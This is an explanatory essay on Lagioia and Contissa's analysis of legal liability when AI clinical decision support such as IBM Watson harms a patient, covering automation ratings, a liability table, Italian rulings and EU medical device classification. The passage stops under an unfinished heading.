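# Francesca Lagioia and Giuseppe Contissa on liability for AI medical decision support

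## The 2020 article, IBM Watson and the basic rules of medical liability

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about diagnosis or treatment. Researchers have built such systems since the 1970s, and many newer ones learn from data instead of following rules that experts wrote. When a doctor follows the software's advice and this harms the patient, a court may have to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the company that made the software must pay compensation.

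Lagioia and Contissa (2020) take up that question in *The Strange Case of Dr. Watson*, using the example of IBM's Watson, the computer system that became famous in 2011 for beating human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* and that IBM then offered to hospitals. They argue that liability should follow the division of work. They split a medical decision into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), rate how far the machine performs each, and look for the person or organisation behind whichever function failed. If the machine was doing the work and had passed the strictest EU safety certification, they would generally protect the doctor who trusted it. If the doctor was doing the work, the ordinary rules on medical negligence apply. They want the doctor and the machine to share authority over the decision.

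Lagioia and Contissa are legal scholars. In 2020 Lagioia was a senior research fellow at the European University Institute and an adjunct professor at the University of Bologna, and Contissa was a junior assistant professor at Bologna and a part-time professor at the Institute. Their article originated in a workshop on data-driven decision making in Pavia in October 2018. Santosuosso and Pinotti (2020) collected the contributions in *Data-Driven Decision Making*, published that January, with an early version of the Watson article as the last chapter. The longer version appeared in the *European Journal of Legal Studies* that November. Lagioia also published a monograph in Italian in 2020 on AI in health care, which includes the Watson analysis in a wider study that extends to criminal law. Watson's reputation was collapsing while the text was being developed, so the dates matter a little.

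### Three possible defendants

Luxton (2019), in *Should Watson Be Consulted for a Second Opinion?*, discusses a fictional 63-year-old patient, Ms L. Her oncologist diagnoses acute myeloid leukaemia, but chemotherapy barely helps, and the oncologist wonders whether to ask Watson. Suppose, going beyond Luxton's case, that the oncologist does ask. Watson puts the wrong disease at the top of its list, the oncologist treats Ms L for it, and she loses months in which the right drug would have worked.

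She could sue the oncologist for negligence. She would have to show that the oncologist fell below the standard of care, meaning the level of skill and caution the law expects of a competent doctor in that field, and that this lapse caused her harm. A wrong diagnosis is not negligent in itself, since competent oncologists also get hard cases wrong. The dispute would be over whether a competent oncologist with the same test results would have accepted Watson's suggestion. For example, Luxton says a doctor would risk liability by adopting a drug regimen that Watson recommends and ignoring warning signs in the patient's data, on the assumption that Watson has already taken them into account.

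She could also sue the hospital. In most legal systems, a hospital is liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs. It may also be liable for its own failings, such as installing the system without training anyone to use it.

Her claim against IBM, as the producer, would instead fall under product liability, which covers harm caused by a defective product. Ms L would not have to prove that IBM was careless, but she would have to prove that Watson was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Under the 1985 EU directive that Lagioia and Contissa work from, a product is defective if it is less safe than people may legitimately expect, given how the producer presented it, what it was for, and the state of the art when it went on sale. This test is harder to apply to Watson than to a pacemaker that stops. A system that ranks diagnoses by probability will sometimes rank a wrong one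 first even when it works as designed, so one wrong answer does not prove a defect.

Ms L could therefore well lose against all three, because the oncologist behaved reasonably, the hospital trained its staff, and the software performed as well as anyone could expect.

### From a question to a ranked list

The core of Watson was a software architecture called DeepQA (QA stands for "question answering"). Developers trained it on documents in which human experts had marked pairs of questions and answers. The system learned from these examples to connect a question with its likely answers, and it could then work on unmarked text.

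In Ms L's case, the oncologist would enter a query with her symptoms and test results. DeepQA parses the query to identify the important items and the type of answer needed, here the name of a disease. It searches her records for relevant clinical and family history, and a very large body of medical literature for candidate answers. Each candidate, such as a particular leukaemia or another blood disorder, becomes a hypothesis. The system looks for evidence for and against each hypothesis and uses a range of scoring methods to rate how strongly that evidence bears on the answer. It then merges the scores into a ranked list of diagnoses, each with a confidence score. The oncologist can trace each diagnosis back to the evidence used to score it, such as symptoms, family history or current medication, and can choose any entry or reject the whole list. For the quiz show alone, IBM's scientists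 combined more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding sources, generating hypotheses and ranking them.

MYCIN, a Stanford program that identified the bacteria behind blood infections and recommended treatment, relied instead on if-then rules. (Lagioia and Contissa date it to the early 1980s, though the thesis they cite for it, by Edward Shortliffe, is from 1974.) A rule might say that if the organism has certain features and the patient has certain symptoms, then the cause is probably a particular bacterium. Programs of this kind reason forwards from the data to a conclusion, or backwards from a suspected conclusion to the data that would support it. Someone who doubts the result can, at least in principle, go through the rules and find the bad one. But experts' knowledge, including what they knew tacitly or took for common sense, had to be written in a formal language in advance,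 and medicine kept changing. Lagioia and Contissa blame this difficulty for the failure of such programs to transform medical practice.

Lagioia and Contissa find three things new in Watson and its successors. First, the system learns from data, so there may be no expert who wrote the rule behind a given answer. Second, it has many components, and its training data also shape the result, which makes it harder to establish what caused an injury, as Ms L has to do. Third, it has what they call "unpredictability by design", because it has to respond to cases that nobody defined beforehand, its training data change, and its source code does not fully explain its behaviour.

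The last new feature is Watson's stronger influence on the doctor's decision, even though Lagioia and Contissa rate it as only supporting the final choice. They cite estimates from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer hospital that helped to train Watson, that only about 20 per cent of the knowledge doctors use in diagnosis and treatment rests on evidence from trials, and that keeping up with new medical publications would take at least 160 hours of reading a week. A doctor will hesitate to overrule a machine that can process all those publications, cites clinical evidence and has a reputation for diagnosing better than people do.

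### Whether Watson diagnosed better than doctors

Watson's reputation rested on little evidence. Lagioia and Contissa write that experiments at Sloan Kettering suggest Watson's diagnoses were more accurate than physicians', but the only figures they give are success rates for lung cancer of 90 per cent for Watson and 50 per cent for human doctors. Their source is a *Wired* report of 11 February 2013, which relied on a claim by Samuel Nussbaum (they spell it "Nessbaum"). Nussbaum was chief medical officer of the American health insurer WellPoint (SiliconANGLE, *Watson in Healthcare Goes Live at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, WellPoint*, 2013). Three days before the *Wired* report, WellPoint, IBM and Sloan Kettering had jointly announced two commercial Watson products, one of them for lung cancer (Fitzgerald, *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially*, 2013). Lagioia and Contissa cite no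 trial that supports this claim by IBM's business partner.

Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation that the medical news site STAT first ran in 2017, examined Watson for Oncology, the version that recommended cancer treatments. It found that the recommendations came from human trainers, who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics, rather than from patterns that Watson had found in data. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, likewise class the product as a knowledge-based system with limited machine learning, built on American treatment guidelines and the expertise of Sloan Kettering's doctors. This undercuts the accuracy claim, and it also means that the product hospitals used was closer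 to MYCIN than Lagioia and Contissa suppose. An injured patient's lawyer might have had an easier case, because identifiable people had taught the system what to recommend.

In 2018 STAT obtained slides that a senior Watson Health executive had presented inside IBM. The slides listed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", as quoted in KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. In one example, according to Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018), the system recommended that a patient with severe bleeding be given a drug that can cause fatal haemorrhage. The slides attributed the problems to training on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data, and to reliance on a handful of specialists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe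 and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. IBM called the program a success and said it had helped to care for 84,000 patients. No regulator checked these recommendations before they reached American doctors. Luxton notes that Watson counted in the United States as a management tool under physicians' control and not as a medical device.

Watson also had a more basic technical problem. Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, reported that its language processing struggled to make sense of medical text, a task DeepQA was supposed to be good at. Lagioia and Contissa cite this article in a footnote for a different point, and their conclusion still treats the ability to outperform medical experts as established.

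The systematic evidence is mixed, and it measures agreement with doctors, which is an imperfect test of Watson's advice. Wu and colleagues found 26 studies, from China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States, that compared Watson for Oncology's recommendations with those of doctors. They reported agreement ranging from 23.2 per cent, among 95 South Korean breast cancer patients, to 95.83 per cent, among 24 Chinese women with ovarian cancer. Their tables also contain a lower figure, 11.9 per cent for 42 Chinese patients with stomach cancer. Some of the disagreement came from reimbursement rules rather than medical judgement. When South Korea began to reimburse newer biological drugs for advanced bowel cancer, agreement there fell from 64.2 to 20.3 per cent, because Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy.

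When Watson and the doctors disagreed, either could have been right, so agreement rates do not measure accuracy. A few researchers looked at survival. In one study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the others. This result is hard to interpret. In a bowel cancer study with a similar result, advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement and shorter survival, so the severity of the illness may account for much of the gap. None of this work shows that Watson diagnosed better than doctors, and most of it concerns treatment for patients who already had a diagnosis.

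The claim about influence holds up better. Wu and colleagues include an American study of 88 breast cancer cases in which breast cancer specialists agreed with Watson 80.8 per cent of the time, with or without its advice. Agreement rose from 60.7 to 88.5 per cent among specialists in blood cancers once they had the advice, and from 62.5 to 87.9 per cent among novices in breast cancer. Their choices may have improved, but the figures can't show whether they did. The liability problem arises either way, because Watson influenced the doctors least equipped to check its advice, and there was no proof that the advice was better than their own judgement.

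Hospitals lost interest in Watson, and by 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to the trade magazine MM+M. Watson Health had revenue of nearly $1 billion but was not profitable. Lohr (2021) wrote in *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson* that by July 2021 IBM had settled for a humbler vision of the technology. In 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

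### A stronger case than Watson

Medical AI now has the kind of evidence that Watson lacked. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

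Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening and the next one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, but it ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. England launched its own trial in November 2026, which is to involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening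 trial* (2026).

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the Swedish researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Finding tumours in images is also a narrower job than the open-ended diagnosis IBM had in mind for Watson. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76 per cent on written cases, doctors without it scored 74, and the model alone scored 92. That a machine can diagnose better than doctors is therefore no longer only a sales claim, at least on written cases, although access to the model barely improved the doctors' scores in that trial.

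In the Swedish trial, 82 women in the AI group developed an interval cancer. Some tumours grow after a clear mammogram, so screening did not necessarily fail all of these women. But if a woman's tumour was visible and the software gave her mammogram a low risk score, one radiologist would have read it instead of two. If that radiologist missed the tumour, the woman could blame the radiologist, the hospital that gave up the second reader, or the producer of the software.

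## How the division of work between doctor and machine assigns liability

To decide whether the radiologist, the hospital or the producer is liable in such a case, Lagioia and Contissa start from task-responsibility. This is the duty to perform a given task correctly, and it comes with a role in an organisation or system. A radiologist's task is to read the images, a nurse's is to record allergies, and a software company's is to choose how its program filters a patient's file. They argue that when a complex system fails, someone has usually left a task undone or done it badly, so the search for a defendant should begin with whoever had that task.

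Task-responsibility only narrows the search, since the patient still has to prove negligence, or a defect if the defendant is a producer.

Software can't pay damages, so Lagioia and Contissa hold that when a machine takes over a task, the risk of liability moves from the person who used to do it to the organisations that designed, deployed, maintained or certified the machine or defined its uses.

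### Origins in air traffic control

Contissa first worked on this idea for aviation. In *Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management* (Contissa, 2011), he noted that the law mainly held controllers and pilots liable, and asked how far new automatic tools might shift liability to manufacturers, system developers and organisations. One problem he left open came from the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people. A controller told one crew to descend while its onboard collision-avoidance system told it to climb. The crew obeyed the controller and descended. The other aircraft's crew also descended, as its own system instructed. Contissa asked which signal should take priority and when people may override the machine, which is much the same problem a doctor faces when disagreeing with a CDSS.

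The research continued in the ALIAS project (Addressing the Liability Impact of Automated Systems), which ran from 2011 to 2016 within the European programme to modernise air traffic management. The project's main product was the "Legal Case", a procedure for finding liability problems, preferably while engineers can still change the design. *Liability and automation* (Marti, Bannon and colleagues, 2011) already listed health care among the fields with similar problems.

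*Classification and Argumentation Maps as support tools for liability assessment in ATM* (Contissa, Sartor and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps for assessing liability. First, a team of lawyers, engineers and other specialists collects background information, rates how automated the technology is and lists the ways it could fail. The team then links each failure to the kinds of liability it could create, and tests each link with diagrams of arguments and counterarguments. For example, if the processors in a collision-avoidance system are too slow to update its advice, the possible claims include product liability and claims against the organisations and managers involved. Next, the team proposes changes to the design or the contracts, and finally reports its findings.

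According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ALIAS II* (2016), the project's final report, the team tried the procedure on a new collision-avoidance system and on remotely piloted aircraft. The aviation experts who took part found it generally easy to follow and its recommendations useful. This suggests that the procedure helps designers foresee disputes, but it is not evidence that courts would or should divide liability in the same way. Lagioia and Contissa need something closer to such evidence when they use the same reasoning to argue who ought to pay for a patient's injury.

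### Watson's four ratings

The first step of the Legal Case uses the Level of Automation Taxonomy (LOAT), from which Lagioia and Contissa take their four functions. Each function has its own scale. At level 0 a person works unaided, at level 1 the person has simple non-digital aids, and automation begins at level 2. The scales for acquiring and analysing information end at level 5, the scale for deciding at 6 and the scale for acting at 8. A machine can be at the top of one scale and at the bottom of another, as Watson is.

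- **Acquiring information: A5, full automation.** Watson combines health records, medical literature and trial reports, and filters or highlights what is relevant. Its designers set the criteria in advance, and doctors can't see them.
- **Analysing information: B5, full automation.** Watson compares and evaluates the data using parameters that its designers also fixed, through a process that doctors can't inspect.
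- **Deciding: C2, automated decision support.** The doctor may pick any diagnosis on Watson's list or supply another, for instance because the doctor knows something about the patient that the system does not.
- **Acting: D0, manual.** Doctors and nurses give the treatment without any involvement by Watson.

The A5 rating is a little too high, since someone still has to enter Ms L's symptoms and test results. Lagioia and Contissa also say that a full assessment should be based on a system's technical specifications and how its users are meant to work with it. They rated Watson from published descriptions, which differed from the oncology product that hospitals used.

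A bigger problem with the C2 rating is that it measures the doctor's formal freedom, not the machine's actual influence. In the American breast cancer study, Watson's advice swayed novices but not breast cancer specialists, yet Watson would get a C2 with both groups. The rating leaves out this influence even though Lagioia and Contissa themselves write that systems like Watson are "purposely designed to interfere" with human decisions.

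In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), including the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini, distinguish the formal degree of automation from how independently the doctor actually judges. They cite radiology research showing that doctors stay most independent when the software gives a second reading. Doctors are less likely to depart from its output when it reads first or removes the images it classes as clear. All of these systems could be rated C2, because the radiologist is formally free to disagree.

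The rating also depends on which decision is being rated. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists decided whether a woman needed further tests, so the software only supported that decision. But its risk score determined whether a second radiologist would look at the images, and that decision was close to automatic. If the injured woman's complaint is that nobody took a second look, the C2 rating for the diagnosis doesn't apply to the decision she is complaining about.

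Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who originated such scales in 1978, has said that he never meant them as "a prescription for designing automation" (reported in Canellas and Haga, 2020). Using them to divide compensation is even further from their original purpose. A LOAT rating can be useful evidence of who was supposed to do what, but a court would also need evidence of how doctors used the system in practice.

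### Who may be liable for each failure

Lagioia and Contissa then suppose that a patient has died after a wrong diagnosis or treatment, and ask which function failed. For decisions, they distinguish six combinations of right or wrong advice that the doctor follows or rejects. The table gives their answers. "Certifiers" are the notified body (an organisation that an EU state designates to assess medical devices before they are sold) and the panel of experts who may take part in the assessment.

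| What went wrong | Who may be liable |
|---|---|
| **Acquiring:** the records, literature or trial reports were wrong or incomplete | Neither the staff using Watson nor those who developed or certified it |
| **Acquiring:** Watson failed to find or select relevant information | Producer; certifiers who assessed the design; staff who ignored an alert or should have noticed the gap |
| **Analysing:** Watson evaluated the information badly | Producer; certifiers who assessed the design; staff who ignored an alert |
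| **Deciding:** diagnosis and treatment right, doctor follows | Nobody, as there was no failure at this stage |
| **Deciding:** diagnosis and treatment right, doctor rejects | Doctor, if negligent |
| **Deciding:** diagnosis right, treatment wrong, doctor follows | Producer; certifiers, if problems appeared in clinical testing; doctor who had good evidence against the advice or overlooked the patient's circumstances |
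| **Deciding:** diagnosis right, treatment wrong, doctor rejects | Doctor, if the doctor's own choice was negligent |
| **Deciding:** diagnosis and treatment wrong, doctor follows | Producer; certifiers, if problems appeared in clinical testing; doctor who had good evidence against the advice |
| **Deciding:** diagnosis and treatment wrong, doctor rejects | Doctor, if the doctor's own choice was negligent |
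| **Acting:** for example, a nurse gives an overdose | The staff who gave the treatment |

Lagioia and Contissa rely heavily on certification to protect a doctor who followed wrong advice. If the doctor rejected right advice, liability depends largely on whether doctors have a duty to follow the machine, and Lagioia and Contissa doubt that they do.

The six combinations leave some cases out. A doctor may accept Watson's diagnosis and reject its treatment, or a wrong diagnosis may come with a treatment that happens to work. Watson also gives its advice as a ranked list, which makes the combinations harder to apply. Suppose Ms L's real disease was second on the list, with a confidence score of 30 per cent against 35 for the disease at the top. It's hard to say whether this advice was right or wrong, and the table has no row for advice that was somewhat misleading.

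The patient sometimes also has to find out which function failed. The producer is the main target whether Watson selected the wrong information or analysed it badly. But if the information was wrong before Watson used it, Lagioia and Contissa clear both the staff and the producer, whereas if Watson overlooked correct information, the producer may be liable. Yet they also argue that the complexity of these systems makes it hard to trace the cause of an injury.

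When the table assigns liability to the producer, the doctor benefits, but the patient may have a weaker claim and get nothing. Wei and colleagues note that, because the European test for a defect concerns safety, a producer could argue that an algorithm that missed a tumour merely performed poorly. They also cite a 2018 study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. They expect patients to sue the doctor or the hospital instead when a claim against the producer is too hard to prove.

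### A drug for a pregnant patient

In Lagioia and Contissa's best example, Watson fails to detect that a woman is pregnant and recommends a drug that can seriously harm the foetus. The doctor prescribes it.

In one version, Watson lacked the information and its interface gave no alert, so the producer may be liable for a badly designed interface. American courts have accepted a similar argument about aviation charts, in a case Contissa described in his 2011 paper. An insurer blamed a crash on a chart of the approach to Las Vegas airport. The chart's data were correct, but its graphics conflicted with its words and numbers, and the trial judge found that this made it a defective product. By analogy, software that processes its data correctly could still be defective because of what it shows or fails to show the doctor.

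If Watson warned that information about pregnancy was missing and the staff ignored the warning, they may be liable for negligence. Certification would not protect them, because the warning gave them a specific reason not to rely on the recommendation.

In the last version, the doctor knew that the woman was pregnant and prescribed the drug anyway. The doctor is then negligent for overlooking the pregnancy, which Watson had no information about. This follows from the C2 rating, since the doctor was free to reject the advice and had the information needed to do so.

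In the first version, the patient could have a claim against the doctor as well as the producer. Lagioia and Contissa don't protect a doctor who should have known that information was missing, and a competent doctor would ask about pregnancy before prescribing a drug known to harm a foetus. Producers have an incentive to add an alert for every gap in a patient's record, because each alert moves some of the risk to the staff. Lagioia and Contissa don't discuss how many alerts a doctor can reasonably be expected to read.

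If the woman had told a nurse about her pregnancy and the nurse had forgotten to record it, Watson would have had no record of the pregnancy to detect. This would be a failure in the source data, for which Lagioia and Contissa hold neither the staff using Watson nor its makers liable.

### When the source data were wrong

The patient may still have someone to sue in such a case. Lagioia and Contissa say that the original mistake may come from a person who recorded something wrongly or from a faulty device, such as an electrocardiograph. Under their principle, liability would fall on the nurse who had the task of recording the pregnancy, or on the producer of the faulty device, but they don't draw this conclusion.

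Liability is harder to assign when the mistake is in the medical literature. If Watson relied on a published trial with false results, the patient has little prospect of suing the researchers, and the doctor had no reason to doubt Watson. Lagioia and Contissa would also clear the producer. That seems too generous, because somebody at the company chose which literature to include and how often to check it for retractions. On their own theory, this is a task, and the producer should be liable for doing it badly.

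Lagioia and Contissa also don't specify where source data end and design begins. According to IBM's internal slides, Watson made unsafe recommendations partly because it was trained on a few hypothetical cases. If those cases count as source information, nobody behind Watson is liable for them, but IBM may be liable if choosing them was part of the design. The second reading is more convincing, since IBM and its partners selected the cases.

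### The hospital's liability

The hospital doesn't appear in any of the Watson scenarios, although it usually buys the system, decides who will use it and sets how much time they have. Lagioia and Contissa's general principle does cover organisations that deploy and maintain a technology. In the air traffic method, Contissa, Sartor and colleagues separated errors that directly cause an accident from "latent conditions", such as poor training or badly organised work, which may lie unnoticed for weeks or longer. They also asked what managers were responsible for, as well as users and developers. The Watson scenarios don't examine latent conditions or the responsibility of managers.

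In Italy, where both authors worked, this leaves out the hospital, the most obvious defendant. Under Article 7 of Law 24/2017, a public or private hospital is liable in contract for the intentional or negligent conduct of the health professionals it uses, even if they are not its employees. The doctor is normally liable only in tort, the law of wrongs outside a contract, unless he or she made a separate contract with the patient. As Wei and colleagues explain, a patient who sues in tort must prove the doctor's negligence and has five years to sue. In contract, the law typically presumes fault and the patient has ten years.

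If Ms L were a patient in Bologna, her lawyer would probably sue the hospital first. She would have to prove that the treatment harmed her. The hospital would then have to show that it had met its obligations, or that something beyond its control had prevented it. Those obligations include providing suitable equipment and organisation as well as competent staff. If the hospital lost, it could recover money from the oncologist under Article 9 only for intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence.

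This closes much of the gap in liability for source data. The hospital is liable for the nurse's failure to record the pregnancy, and it would have to answer for a faulty electrocardiograph. Its liability for a hidden defect in Watson is less certain. The hospital could argue that it had bought a certified product and could not have discovered the defect, and Law 24/2017 has no specific rule on AI.

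Contissa's 2011 paper offers an argument for holding the hospital liable. He compared the user of an automated system to an employer, who is liable for an employee's wrongs even without being able to foresee them. He argued that the user has chosen to rely on the machine's reasoning and so has to accept the results. This fits the hospital much better than the doctor, because the hospital made that choice. Applying it to the doctor would also contradict the 2020 article, which protects doctors who trust a certified system.

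### Three alternatives

Under common enterprise liability, the companies and people who bring a technology into use count as one enterprise and are jointly liable for the harm it causes. A patient like Ms L would not have to prove whether the fault lay in the training data, the software or the way the hospital installed it. The American law professor David Vladeck proposed this approach for driverless cars in 2014, and Hannah Sullivan and Scott Schweikart discussed it for medical AI in 2019.

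The drawback is that careful members of the group pay for careless ones, which weakens each member's reason to take care. Doctors would also object to sharing the bill for software that they did not choose and can't inspect. To combine the two approaches, the producer and the hospital could jointly compensate the patient, then use an analysis like Lagioia and Contissa's to divide the cost between themselves. They have the technical records, so they can find out what went wrong more easily than a patient can.

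Wei and colleagues keep the level of automation as a factor but add explainability, meaning how well a system can justify its conclusions to a doctor. They compare an "Oracle", which gives no reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains itself as another doctor would. Both could have the same LOAT ratings, but the doctor's liability would differ.

With the Oracle, the doctor can't tell when the advice is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the system is right and *L* the cost of full liability. A doctor who rejects correct advice bears the full cost, so always rejecting has an expected cost of *pL*. A doctor who follows wrong advice can shift part of the blame to the producer and bears only a share *x* of the cost, so always following has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*xL*. Following costs less whenever *p* is greater than *x*/(1 + *x*). If the doctor would bear half the cost, following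 costs less even when the system is right only slightly more than a third of the time. Wei and colleagues regard this as a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors act to avoid lawsuits rather than to help the patient. Their calculation leaves out the doctor's own diagnostic skill, so it best describes a doctor who has no idea whether the advice is right.

With the AI Colleague, the doctor can check the reasoning and is fully liable for following a bad argument or rejecting a good one. Wei and colleagues calculate how diligent a doctor must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, before checking each case is safer than always agreeing with the system. For a system that is right 70 per cent of the time, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.81 if the system is half explainable and 0.5 if it is fully explainable, so good explanations make independent judgement safer even for less diligent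 doctors. The producer remains liable if an explanation misrepresents how the system reached its conclusion in a way that a diligent doctor could not have noticed.

This improves on the LOAT, but the formula rests on assumptions, not measurements. Wei and colleagues assume, for instance, that doctors catch a larger share of errors when the system is more accurate. The opposite is at least as plausible, since people may stop checking a machine that is almost always right. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, also point out that doctors can't always use explanations effectively, and that an explanation of an opaque system is an approximation that can mislead. If so, it would be unfair to shift liability to doctors because the software provides explanations.

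Claudia Giorgetti, Arianna Giorgetti and Rafael Boscolo-Berto, who work in law, legal medicine and anatomy, call a CDSS a "co-decision maker". With an X-ray machine, the device records the patient's condition and the doctor does the reasoning, whereas a CDSS combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and produces a recommendation that the doctor could adopt without further thought. They conclude that it would be unreasonable to hold the doctor solely liable. They cite the Watson article and agree that responsibility should follow the division of tasks, but they look more closely at the conditions in which doctors work.

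In Lagioia and Contissa's example, a clinic buys a system that outperforms doctors and tells its doctors to review the output instead of examining patients fully themselves. Because reviewing is faster, the clinic also gives each doctor more patients, and soon the doctors only have time to approve the output. Although they formally supervise the system, they risk becoming a "liability sponge" that absorbs blame belonging to the producer or the clinic. The phrase comes from a history of aviation autopilots, which found that the law still focused on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the flying.

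This system would rate C2 on the LOAT both before and after the clinic increased the workload. Giorgetti and colleagues would ask whether the doctors had the time and training to disagree, which is a better question for a court. But they offer no rule for dividing liability based on the answer, and they say it is still unclear which factors should count and how to weigh them.

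## When safety certification protects the doctor who trusted the system

A doctor who has no time to check a clinical decision support system has to trust it, and Lagioia and Contissa use EU safety certification to decide when that trust is reasonable. A medical device's risk class determines its conformity assessment, the procedure by which the producer shows before sale that the device meets EU requirements. Lagioia and Contissa argue that if outside experts carry out a demanding assessment, the CE mark is more than a formality. The doctor can then invoke what they call the legitimate expectation principle, which allows doctors to rely on a properly certified device without being at fault for a hidden defect.

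Lagioia and Contissa argue that if the producer assesses its own device, the CE mark has only "formal relevance" and doesn't protect the doctor. They therefore want systems like Watson to be in class III, the highest risk class.

### Two Italian rulings

The last step in the argument relies on two rulings by Italy's Court of Cassation, the country's highest court for civil and criminal cases. In ruling 40897/2011, as Lagioia and Contissa summarise it, the court held that the CE mark is significant for class III devices that have passed the full quality assurance procedure, because it creates a relationship of trust between the doctor and the notified body. In ruling 18140/2012, on deaths caused by defective CE-marked devices, the court accepted that the principle could protect the doctor unless the defect was manifest and easy to recognise.

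Lagioia and Contissa don't mention class III in their summary of the 2012 ruling. If a CE mark on a lower-class device can also protect a doctor, the case for moving Watson to class III is weaker. The ruling came from the court's fourth section, which hears criminal negligence cases. A doctor who has committed no crime may still owe compensation, so the ruling only indirectly supports a rule about who pays.

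The exception for manifest defects is hard to apply to software. A doctor can see that an implant is cracked, but a wrong diagnosis from Watson looks just like a right one. The exception would probably cover advice that plainly contradicts the patient's records, or a mistake that the doctor has seen the system make before. If the system was wrong without being defective, the doctor must argue instead that a competent doctor would have accepted the advice.

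Lagioia and Contissa also connect the principle to the 1985 Product Liability Directive (85/374). Article 6 refers to the safety that people may expect, but as a test of whether a product is defective and so whether its producer is liable. The two cases they cite, on infected blood and faulty heart devices, also concerned producers. Neither the directive nor these cases settle whether a doctor was negligent.

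Lagioia and Contissa make a smaller mistake when they cite Article 3 of the same 1985 directive for a list of safety criteria that includes European standards, Commission recommendations and codes of good practice. That article defines who counts as a producer. The list comes from Article 3 of the General Product Safety Directive (2001/95), which a new regulation replaced in December 2024. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument much, since the doctor's protection depends on the Italian rulings.

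The Italian law firm Portolano Cavallo takes a more cautious view of certification. In *AI and healthcare*, it accepts that a doctor may rely on a certified device's safety and performance, but adds that certification does not automatically exclude liability, which depends on the case and on the device's role in the patient's care.

### Watson's uncertain risk class

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017) sorts devices into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11 of Annex VIII, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa by default. It moves up to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health.

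Lagioia and Contissa give two reasons why this leaves Watson's class uncertain. First, the possible harm depends on the patient, so it can only be assessed case by case, after the system has been designed. If a patient dies, it may be impossible to tell whether the wrong diagnosis or the disease caused the death. Second, the class depends on the purpose the producer states, while the danger comes from how doctors actually use the advice.

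The point about individual patients is weak. Under Rule 11, the class depends on what a decision may cause, so nobody has to prove what killed a particular patient. If several parts of a rule apply, the strictest one counts. Choosing the wrong treatment for leukaemia can kill, so on a literal reading Watson already belongs in class III.

Official guidance gives Lagioia and Contissa better support, though they don't discuss it. In October 2019 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national authorities, published guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11. Under this guidance, the software's class depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's information contributes to the decision. Software that diagnoses a critical condition falls into class III, while software that only informs the doctor falls into class IIa. One example given for class IIa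 is software that lists and ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene mutation, which is very close to what Watson for Oncology did.

The group revised the guidance in June 2025. According to the blog post *EC revised guidance on qualification* (2025), the revision clarified the part of Rule 11 on decision-making software, added examples, and explained software built from modules more fully. None of the main changes the post lists makes automation a criterion. The guidance is not binding, so a court could still read Rule 11 more strictly.

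### Automation as a measure of risk

Lagioia and Contissa propose classifying these systems by their level of automation and by how clinicians use them in practice. They compare Watson with AlertWatch:OR, which gives anaesthesiologists a secondary way to monitor patients during surgery. They consider AlertWatch less risky because it only adds information, whereas Watson suggests a specific decision. They would put Watson in class III because it fully automates the acquisition and analysis of information.

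The comparison is sensible, but automation alone is a poor measure of risk. Software that grades acne from a photograph may automate every step before treatment, yet its mistakes will rarely do lasting harm, while an error in a simple chemotherapy dose calculator, which automates much less, can kill a patient. Automation would work better as an addition to the severity test in Rule 11 than as a replacement. It's also unclear which of the four LOAT ratings should count when they differ as widely as Watson's do.

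Classifying a device by how doctors use it is difficult because producers need to know the class before they sell the device, and doctors' habits only become visible afterwards. Article 51 of the Medical Device Regulation partly solves this problem. The European Commission can move a device or a group of devices to another class on public health grounds, if new scientific evidence or experience on the market justifies it. If studies showed that doctors were approving a system's advice without checking it, the Commission could reclassify the system without waiting for a new law.

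### What the assessment involves

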